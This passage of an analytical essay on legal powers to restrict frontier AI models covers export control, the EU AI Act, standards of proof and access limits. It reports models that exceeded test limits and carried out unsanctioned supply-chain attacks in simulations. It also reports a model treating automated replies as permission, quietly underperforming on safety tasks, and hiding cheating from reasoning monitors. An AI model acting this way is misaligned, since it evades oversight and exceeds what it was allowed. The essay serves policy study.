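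The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). In late June, HSF Kramer found that they had not yet published the framework's procedures, standards or definitions. The central test is also classified. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a developer that sees its own result cannot check whether a competitor faced the same standard.

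Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. The June letter imposed a licence requirement on two models, but it probably did not legally contradict this clause. The clause limits only what agencies may do under section 3, and a later clause preserves their existing powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so Anthropic could not have relied on section 3(c) to defeat the letter.

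In practice, the framework and the export power work together. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already called the system voluntary in form while stressing the classified tests and review period behind it. HSF Kramer goes further and doubts that a review is voluntary if refusing it might bring last-minute export controls. Reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request support that concern. Cooperation does not guarantee that a company will avoid restrictions, because Anthropic had given officials access to Fable 5 before its release and still received the letter.

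### Other American powers

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, had surveyed the alternatives before these events. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked which existing powers could help the government track or license advanced AI. They deliberately included some that were unlikely to work. The table gives a selection.

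| Power | What it allows | Likelihood of use for AI oversight, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Collecting information from companies; giving defence contracts priority and allocating resources | Some parts already in use; others reasonably likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Broad sanctions during a declared economic emergency | Already in use; further use possible |
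| Conditions on federal funding | Making contractors, and perhaps grant recipients, follow set rules | Reasonably likely |
| Consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission | Action against unfair or deceptive business practices; industry studies | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| Atomic Energy Act | Banning disclosure of nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
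| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or shutting down electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency | Unlikely |

Section 606(c) comes closest to a power to shut a system down, but it requires a national emergency, and a fault in one company's classifier may not count as one. The Defense Production Act is better suited to finding out what a developer has built than to stopping it. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, the act was due to expire in September 2025, so anyone relying on it should first check its current status.

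The emergency economic powers offer a better precedent than export control for restricting remote use, because the Treasury has already used them to ban some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has excluded "informational materials" from these powers, and the Harvard essay suggests that Claude's answers may fall within that exception. It concludes that sanctions would have been an even weaker basis for the June order.

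The government can also restrict a developer through its purchasing. When it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, it told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. A Washington appeals court declined in April to pause the designation, reasoning that judges should be reluctant to manage military procurement during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. A California judge, Rita Lin, ruled the designation unlawful in August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. She described the government's supporting record as "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

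That ruling shows that a court may demand evidence for a claim of national security, but it does not decide whether the June letter was lawful, because it concerned a different power. Purchasing powers are also poorly suited to restricting a dangerous model because they leave the general public free to use it, as do the orders against DeepSeek.

### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a law written for this situation, the AI Act. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the company's documents do not show whether the company complies with the act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientific experts. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including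 its source code. It must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the demand, and set a deadline.

Article 93 then allows the Commission to request that the company comply with the act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is called a request, a company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, officials may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding.

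Under Article 93, the Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article does not repeat that condition for withdrawal, which is usually the harsher step. Withdrawal must still be "necessary and appropriate" and, under EU law, proportionate, so a careful Commission would probably evaluate the model first.

The European route ties the restriction much more closely to the danger than the American one does. Officials do not have to describe a safety problem as an export, and a withdrawal applies to the EU market regardless of a user's nationality. A provider could comply by blocking access from Europe, which is easier than checking every user's citizenship. However, the European route is slower, because the two articles contain no procedure for stopping a model within hours, which Commerce's letter did.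 The Commission also could not have used the articles in June, because these powers took effect only on 2 August 2026.

### State laws

California came close to creating a power to stop deployment. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a means of fully shutting down their models and allowed the attorney general to seek a court order against violations. Its successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can sue for fines, but it does not give state officials the power to withdraw a model.

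New York followed a similar path. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced the ban with disclosure requirements and penalties, closer to California's approach. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws can give officials early warning of a dangerous model, but they leave the company to decide whether to withdraw it.

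### Proposals for a power to block deployment

Shortly before the government used export control against Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Amodei, had asked for a federal power to block leading models. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei argued in a June essay for using this power if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should have such a power, through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company has an interest in predictable rules, and strict rules may also burden smaller competitors, but its position did not change when a restriction applied to its own product.

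Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how such a statute could withstand a legal challenge. They propose requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before training it, publishing its weights or selling remote access to it. They base this proposal on the American systems for certifying aircraft, approving medicines and licensing nuclear reactors.

Mark and Scher argue that an agency cannot create this system by itself. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts require clear authority from Congress before an agency claims a new power of great economic and political importance. Both favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so they had no motive to play down the government's existing powers. Bullock and colleagues reached the same conclusion about a full licensing system.

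The objection is weaker against a single letter, because Commerce can say it dealt with one company's products for a few weeks rather than licensing an industry. That answer becomes less convincing if Commerce sends similar letters to other developers, or if companies submit their models for review for fear of receiving a letter. At some point the government would be running a licensing system that Congress has never approved.

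Mark and Scher warn that ordinary agency rulemaking may be too slow for AI, and that a detailed rule about one generation of models could be out of date before it takes effect. They suggest that emergency powers might cover a true emergency, and that Congress give an agency flexible authority to prevent one. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for deciding when the government may switch a model off.

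## Judging the danger when the system's behaviour cannot be explained

Officials with the legal power to restrict a model still need evidence that it is dangerous, and nobody can yet trace a large model's behaviour to its weights. Safety regulators faced the same problem in April 1954, when Britain grounded the Comet, the first jet airliner, after two of the aircraft had broken up in the air within three months. The crashes alone justified the grounding, although investigators did not find the cause, metal fatigue, until that summer. The lack of an explanation was more harmful after the first crash, because the Comet returned to service with modifications based on guesses about the cause, and the second aircraft broke up about two weeks later.

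### Mechanism, behaviour and capability

Explaining a mechanism means identifying the internal computations that produce a result. Predicting behaviour means saying how often a system will do something in given conditions, whatever the reason. To show that a system can do something, a tester only has to get it to do so once under observation.

If officials fear misuse, they need to show that the system has a dangerous capability and that users can get past the safeguards that block it. If they fear that the system will cause damage nobody asked for, they also need to predict how it will behave, since a model that can attack a network may never do so unprompted. They can do both without explaining the mechanism behind the behaviour, although an explanation would help engineers find a narrow fix.

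Developers' own policies work the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the leading companies set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached them, and add safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. None of these steps requires knowing why the model has the capability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also acted before it had an explanation when some of the AI agents it was testing went beyond the limits of the test. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then spent hours and days reading the records, and found that agents had exceeded the limits in 10 of 122 runs.

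In December 2026 AISI reported a clear demonstration of a dangerous capability. It had given several models the goal of taking control of the research systems in Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

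In the test, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Officials can cite the result as evidence that the models can break into a hardened network, but they cannot use it to predict how often an attack on a real company would succeed.

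### What tests can prove

A single success proves that a model can do something. Repeated failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt or stopped too early, but testers can still use statistics to estimate an upper limit on the danger.

If a model misbehaves with probability q in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of q that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model misbehaves in less than about 1 per cent of runs. The true rate may be zero, but it could also be just under 1 per cent, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to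 one in a million would require about three million clean runs.

A real test of Fable 5 shows how useful such a bound is. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a non-profit that studies AI security, describes 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models. The researchers built the attacks from more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

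The formula applies best to the 1,000 random attacks, and gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on their success rate. This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were far stronger than some competitors', but weaker evidence that they were strong enough, because an attacker needs only one success. If 0.3 per cent of such attacks worked, someone who kept trying would succeed after about 330 attempts on average. The limit also does not cover any technique outside the 60 that an attacker may invent. In December 2025 the British government reported that every system AISI had tested was open to some form of bypass, although the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a 40-fold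 improvement.

The bound holds only under conditions like those tested. Three hundred runs with one prompt give hardly any bound for a different prompt, though they give a good one for the prompt tested. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that tests with a single prompt may miss how a model behaves in real use. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a model may respond properly at first and then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

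### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install, so the damage spreads to everyone who uses it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would attempt such attacks without permission during a security exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the whole environment, so Astra could not harm anything real. AISI also turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would try.

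Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were part of the exercise, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

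OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

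Both results can be right, because OpenAI simulated everyday programming work, while AISI simulated a hacking exercise and drew on earlier incidents in which models had broken the rules. A regulator would expect the new model to be safer than the old one from OpenAI's figures alone, but less safe from AISI's. No regulator can predict Astra's behaviour without knowing what work it will do and which safeguards will be on.

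AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result, because the model may have noticed that the environment was artificial and behaved differently as a result. OpenAI also acknowledges that its alignment tests are limited because models can recognise when they are being evaluated.

Investigators can examine the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission to attack and received an automatic instruction to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This reasoning is useful evidence, but it is also an output of the model and may leave out what produced the behaviour.

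In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, such as looking for weaknesses in AI systems, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. If a model can hold back unnoticed, a poor test score is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability.

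### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical level of hacking ability. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company had also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved the critical level for models that could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

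The case for acting on such a statement is that tests tend to reveal dangerous abilities late. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and it says its results show only the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A developer that waits for certainty may become certain only after a real attack. Delaying an unreleased model does relatively little harm, and the developer can end the delay at any time. OpenAI's doubt also proved justified by its own measure when it classified Astra as critical on 1 September.

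Critics can object that danger can never be ruled out. The limit of 3/n shrinks as testers add runs but never reaches zero, and any model could have a hidden ability. If an official could restrict a model just because danger cannot be ruled out, any model on the market could be restricted, and its developer could never produce the evidence to lift the restriction.

One reply is that the statement does distinguish between models if testers can rule out the danger for some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so its developer could reasonably have argued that it lacked this ability, but nobody could reasonably argue the same about Astra after its results. The statement is also more credible from a developer that loses money by making it than from a competitor or a hostile official.

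A second reply is that "ruling out" a danger need not mean being certain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model has no unacceptable hacking ability. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model to cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent each one, defines the test conditions, and connects the results to the overall claim. A critic can challenge a specific step, for example by showing that a task was too easy to represent a real attack. The argument can still fail if the model held back on the tests, but it rests on a claim that the developer can realistically prove.

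These replies work only if someone has defined the danger, because nobody can rule out an undefined one. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. By July 2026 the leading companies had published fuller policies, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some still lacked numerical thresholds.

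Being unable to rule out a danger does not justify an open-ended ban, because it does not show how likely the danger is. It is a much stronger reason for a delay of a few weeks for further testing, especially if the developer or official says in advance which results would settle the question.

Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a much stricter rule for products already on the market. Before suspending public access, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Requiring a written finding is sensible because it commits officials to reasons that others can check. But requiring ongoing harm would prevent the government from acting on a newly discovered danger until it had harmed someone. A better minimum would be a finding that a dangerous capability and a way for attackers to reach it have both been demonstrated.

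### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

In June 2026 the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was and had no common scale for measuring it. In July Anthropic proposed a scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates jailbreaks that affect hacking abilities on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
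|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The jailbreak gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
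| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

In Anthropic's early draft, the sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance because no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

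The draft measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to the flaw at that time, before other tools could find it, the rating would have been high. The same jailbreak would get level 0 now, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

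This rule makes sense for deciding whether to restrict one model, since withdrawing help that is freely available elsewhere achieves little. It also serves Anthropic's interests, because the company's own tests imply that the jailbreak behind the June order would have scored zero. Further tests of the capability gain could have settled whether the technique unlocked more than Amazon's report showed.

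A second weakness of a moving baseline is that each time a company releases a model with weak safeguards, the abilities it makes available stop counting as a gain, so jailbreaks of every other model are rated as less serious. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that measure their risk relative to competitors, because standards could then fall across the industry.

The industry had not adopted a scale for grading jailbreaks by early December 2026, but the Frontier Model Forum had published version 1.0 of one. The forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The scale scores jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four criteria. One criterion is capability gain, and a jailbreak gets the top score for it by making a model about as capable as it would be with no safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework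 grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime. Governments would still have to decide which score justifies which restriction once the scale was finished.

### A threshold for acting

A simple calculation can help with that decision. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm it would cause, r the share of that harm that the restriction would prevent, and C the cost of restricting. The restriction prevents an expected harm of p × r × H. It is worth its cost if this amount exceeds C, or in other words if

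p > C / (r × H).

In a hypothetical case, a government is considering whether to suspend a model that might help criminals attack hospitals and banks. The suspension would cost users and the developer $200 million. If the danger is real, the attacks would do $10 billion of damage, and the suspension would prevent 80 per cent of it, or $8 billion. The government should therefore suspend the model if the chance that the danger is real is above 2.5 per cent ($200 million divided by $8 billion), even if the danger is probably not real.

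If competing models offered the same ability, most criminals would switch to one of them, and the suspension would prevent only 5 per cent of the damage. The threshold would then rise to $200 million divided by $500 million, or 40 per cent, even though the model is as dangerous as before. FAR.AI's results suggest that such switching is a realistic worry, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refused could have turned to a model with far weaker safeguards.

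The government also needs an estimate of p. Suppose officials start with a 1 per cent chance that a model of this kind is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 99. A test then gives a result that is ten times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, they multiply the odds by ten, which gives 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent. That is enough to justify the first suspension but not the second. To go from 1 to 40 per cent, they would need evidence about 66 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not.

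The same reasoning shows why comparisons with other models matter so much. If harmless models produce a worrying result just as often as dangerous ones, the result should leave the estimate at 1 per cent. Anthropic's strongest argument in June was essentially of this kind.

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate, which nobody can measure for a new type of model. If the officials had started at 0.1 per cent, the same test would have brought them only to about 1 per cent, and neither suspension would have met its threshold. Inflating the harm makes a suspension easier to justify. With a claimed harm of $10 trillion, the first threshold falls to 0.0025 per cent, so almost any suspicion is enough, and officials could again justify a suspension on the grounds that "nothing can be ruled out". Officials should therefore publish their figures where they can, and check whether less alarming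 figures would still support the decision.

The formula leaves out several things:

- It adds up everyone's gains and losses without asking who bears them. A small company may go bankrupt so that strangers are slightly safer, and the formula ignores any right that the restriction infringes.
- It compares the restriction only with doing nothing, and not with a narrower measure such as a new classifier.
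- It treats the decision as final. A week's suspension may be worthwhile mainly because of what investigators learn during it, and its cost grows with every further week.
- It ignores how companies will react. As the Atlantic Council points out, they may stop sharing information with the government's testers if what they disclose can lead to a restriction.
- It treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain smaller one. Many people would pay extra to avoid a disaster from which society could not recover.

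The downside of restricting access, C, is also easy to underestimate, because it has to include the harm done when defenders lose access to the model, as some did in June.

### Standards of proof

A court would be uneasy about a restriction based on a 9 per cent chance of danger. In most American civil cases, a party must show that its claim is more likely true than not. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The "clear and convincing evidence" standard lies between the two, and courts give it no exact percentage. Some official acts require less than any of these. Police can arrest a suspect on probable cause, and judges who review an agency's factual findings often ask only whether substantial evidence supports them.

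The US Supreme Court faced a problem much like that of an unexplained AI system in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), where it required clear and convincing evidence before a state may commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. The Texas Supreme Court had accepted the ordinary civil standard, but the justices held that this was too low because a mistake would harm the patient far more than the state. They did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet that standard.

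The second half of this reasoning helps a government that wants to restrict an AI system, since it suggests that the law should not require more certainty than the science can provide. It is also more questionable than the first half, because if experts cannot reliably tell who is dangerous, that is equally a reason to confine fewer people.

A high standard of proof can coexist with a low threshold for risk if the standard applies to facts about the model and the threshold applies to the chance of disaster. Officials could be required to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a model has a certain ability and that a certain technique gets past its safeguards, both of which testers can establish. The chance that somebody will then cause a disaster may still be 9 per cent, and officials would use the threshold calculation to decide whether that is too high. Without this distinction, they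 would either have to prove in advance that a catastrophe will happen or be free to act on a rumour.

The standard of proof should also depend on the stakes. A company loses money when its model is taken offline for a week, and the ordinary civil standard seems sufficient for proving the facts behind such a short suspension. An indefinite restriction, or one that causes an engineer to lose a job, is closer to the loss in *Addington* and should require clear and convincing evidence.

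### Objections to confinement on a prediction

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider how a future AI system with rights might be lawfully suspended. They look to the existing rules for involuntary commitment, quarantine and pretrial detention, which all let the state confine people without proving that they committed a crime. The long debate over those rules is also useful for today's systems, though Alexander and Simon do not think current language models qualify as persons.

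The first objection is that such predictions are often wrong. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists who predicted long-term violence were wrong in about two cases out of three. The Court still allowed the predictions as evidence.

When dangerous models are rare, even a good test produces many false alarms. If the invented example covered 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, a test that flagged 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 9 per cent of the harmless ones would have the strength assumed earlier. It would flag 9 dangerous models and about 89 harmless ones. A government that suspended every flagged model would be wrong about 10 times for each time it was right. At a threshold of 2.5 per cent, suspending them all would still benefit society as a whole, but the owners of the harmless models would bear the losses.

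Critics also point out that when a hospital confines a harmless patient, nobody learns that he would have done nothing, but when it releases a patient who then attacks someone, the public hears about it. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to confine too many people, and regulators of AI will feel the same pressure.

Many people find the moral objection most serious. Locking a person up because of a forecast that he will commit a crime denies him the chance to choose not to. This objection has little force for a current AI model, unless one thinks the model already has interests of its own, but it applies fully to employees who lose their access because of a guess about what people of their nationality might do.

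Predictions about a model could in time become better or worse than those about people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, compares measuring catastrophic risk from AI with measuring the risk that an offender will commit another crime. In both cases, researchers have to infer something they cannot observe from things they can, and check that the measure is accurate and consistent. Criminologists can check their forecasts against the records of thousands of released prisoners, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and each new model may differ from the last.

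Investigators can run a suspended model thousands of times in a closed environment, with its safeguards on and off, and compare it with models that remain on sale. This is an advantage over judging whether a patient is dangerous, because they cannot repeatedly release the same patient to see what he does. Such tests would reveal some of the mistaken suspensions, provided that the government lets independent testers continue their work while the model is offline.

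## Choosing how much of the system's use to restrict

A government with evidence of a danger can take measures ranging from blocking one kind of request to destroying the model. Narrow measures often take the longest to prepare. In June 2026 Anthropic shut Fable 5 down within hours, but took more than two weeks to produce the classifier that satisfied officials. Officials may therefore have only broad measures available on the first day of an emergency, unless the provider has already built narrower ones.

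### From one blocked request to deleted weights

The table applies to a model that the provider serves remotely. The times are rough estimates.

| Measure | What it prevents | Main cost | Speed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one kind of request | Help with a known dangerous task | Stops some harmless requests too | Hours to widen an existing filter; weeks to train a precise one | Yes |
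| Monitor use and retain data | Repeated misuse, once the provider notices it | Users' privacy | Days, if the provider already keeps logs | Monitoring can stop, but a leak of stored data is permanent |
| Remove a capability | Any use of a given tool or skill | Legitimate users lose it as well | Minutes for a tool such as web browsing; weeks or more for retraining | Yes, if the provider keeps the earlier version |
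| Limit use to vetted organisations | Use by unknown customers | Shuts out everyone else, including many defenders | Days with an existing list; months to vet newcomers | Yes |
| Exclude a group of users | Use by that group, if the provider can identify it | Falls on innocent members of the group | Hours if the provider holds the right data | Yes, though some customers may not return |
| Suspend the service | All use by customers | Users lose the service and the provider loses revenue | Hours | Yes |
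| Stop training | A more capable successor | Delay and idle chips | Minutes to hours | Yes, if the developer has saved its progress |
| Delete the weights | Use or theft of the deleted copies | Destroys the investment and the evidence | Hours for known copies; proving that none remain may be impossible | No |

The measures do not get steadily harsher for users. Stopping training takes nothing away from current users, but it also does not restrict a model already on sale. Deletion is the only irreversible measure, and it might also wrong the system if the system had interests of its own.

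Providers usually combine several of the narrower measures. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes one such combination. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, and classifiers check each answer as the model writes it. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds anything the larger model classifies as prohibited. OpenAI may also review the user's other conversations, because an attacker and a defender often ask the same technical question and only their wider behaviour distinguishes them.

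Anthropic uses a milder kind of block for Fable 5. It sends questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The user still gets an answer, but from a model with less dangerous abilities.

Monitoring is most useful against an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts, because the provider can close the account after the first few. It cannot stop an attack that works on the first attempt. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and says that this policy creates real problems with customers. A law firm or a hospital may be unable to accept it.

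### Who chooses the approved users

A provider can limit a model to organisations it trusts instead of releasing it publicly or shutting it down. Anthropic did this with the first Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

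Anthropic added about 150 more partners in June, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives its criteria. A partner qualified only if it met Anthropic's security requirements and a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

These criteria make sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible while giving few users access. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, and one repair protects everyone who installs the update. But the criteria do little for a hospital that runs its own unusual software, or for an independent researcher. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. About 200 organisations had access, at most one in a thousand of that number.

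The selection was also open to pressure. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but neither of Anthropic's two announcements mentions a way for rejected applicants to appeal.

In the spring, the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An anonymous official said the administration feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint". If the official's account is right,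 the government was partly protecting its own use of the system, which is a poor reason to deny a hospital supplier a security tool.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June gave the government a larger role. The company limited the model to about 20 partners at the administration's request. OpenAI said publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes a staff memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) attributes the same description to Bloomberg. The memo is more convincing because Altman was telling his own staff how the process would work.

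Neither the names of the 20 partners nor the reasons for choosing them were public. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, so the choice of partners determined who received the strongest hacking tools and who received them first. A company left off the list would have struggled to object, because OpenAI had agreed to the arrangement voluntarily and there was no formal order to challenge.

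The executive order of 2 June was supposed to make such choices more regular, but Latham & Watkins noted that the criteria for selecting "trusted partners" had yet to be written. The administration finished the framework by early August and showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps among the most sought-after in corporate America.

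In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found that the status still had no established criteria, so nobody could properly assess whether an organisation qualified. It proposes that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. An electricity company could then cite its role in keeping the grid running, and a rival would gain nothing from having better political connections. Officials may have good reasons to keep partners' names secret, since attackers could use a list to choose whom to rob, but those reasons do not apply to the criteria.

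In September 2026, OpenAI restricted the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra and sold access to the rest. According to its launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. This approach restricts ordinary users much less than a closed list does, because a translator or an accountant loses nothing. But it depends entirely on the safeguards, since the dangerous ability is still in the model.

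Both companies let security professionals apply to have fewer of their requests blocked. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a free scheme for legitimate work that overlaps with what attackers do. Applicants must let Anthropic retain data. Since 6 October 2026 the scheme has had three levels of access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists Mythos 5.1 among the models it covers. Accepting applications is better than relying on invitations because researchers the company doesn't know can at least ask for access.

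OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, shows what can still go wrong. In a thread on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, someone who is apparently on the support staff writes that verification "does not support retries or appeals". In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user writes that he lost his approved status when his paid plan lapsed. After he paid again, support told him that it could not override the failed check. Two complaints are not enough to establish how often the system makes mistakes, but they suggest that an applicant who is wrongly refused may have no way to get the decision corrected, which matters a good deal if the person defends networks for a living.

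### A ban the provider cannot carry out selectively

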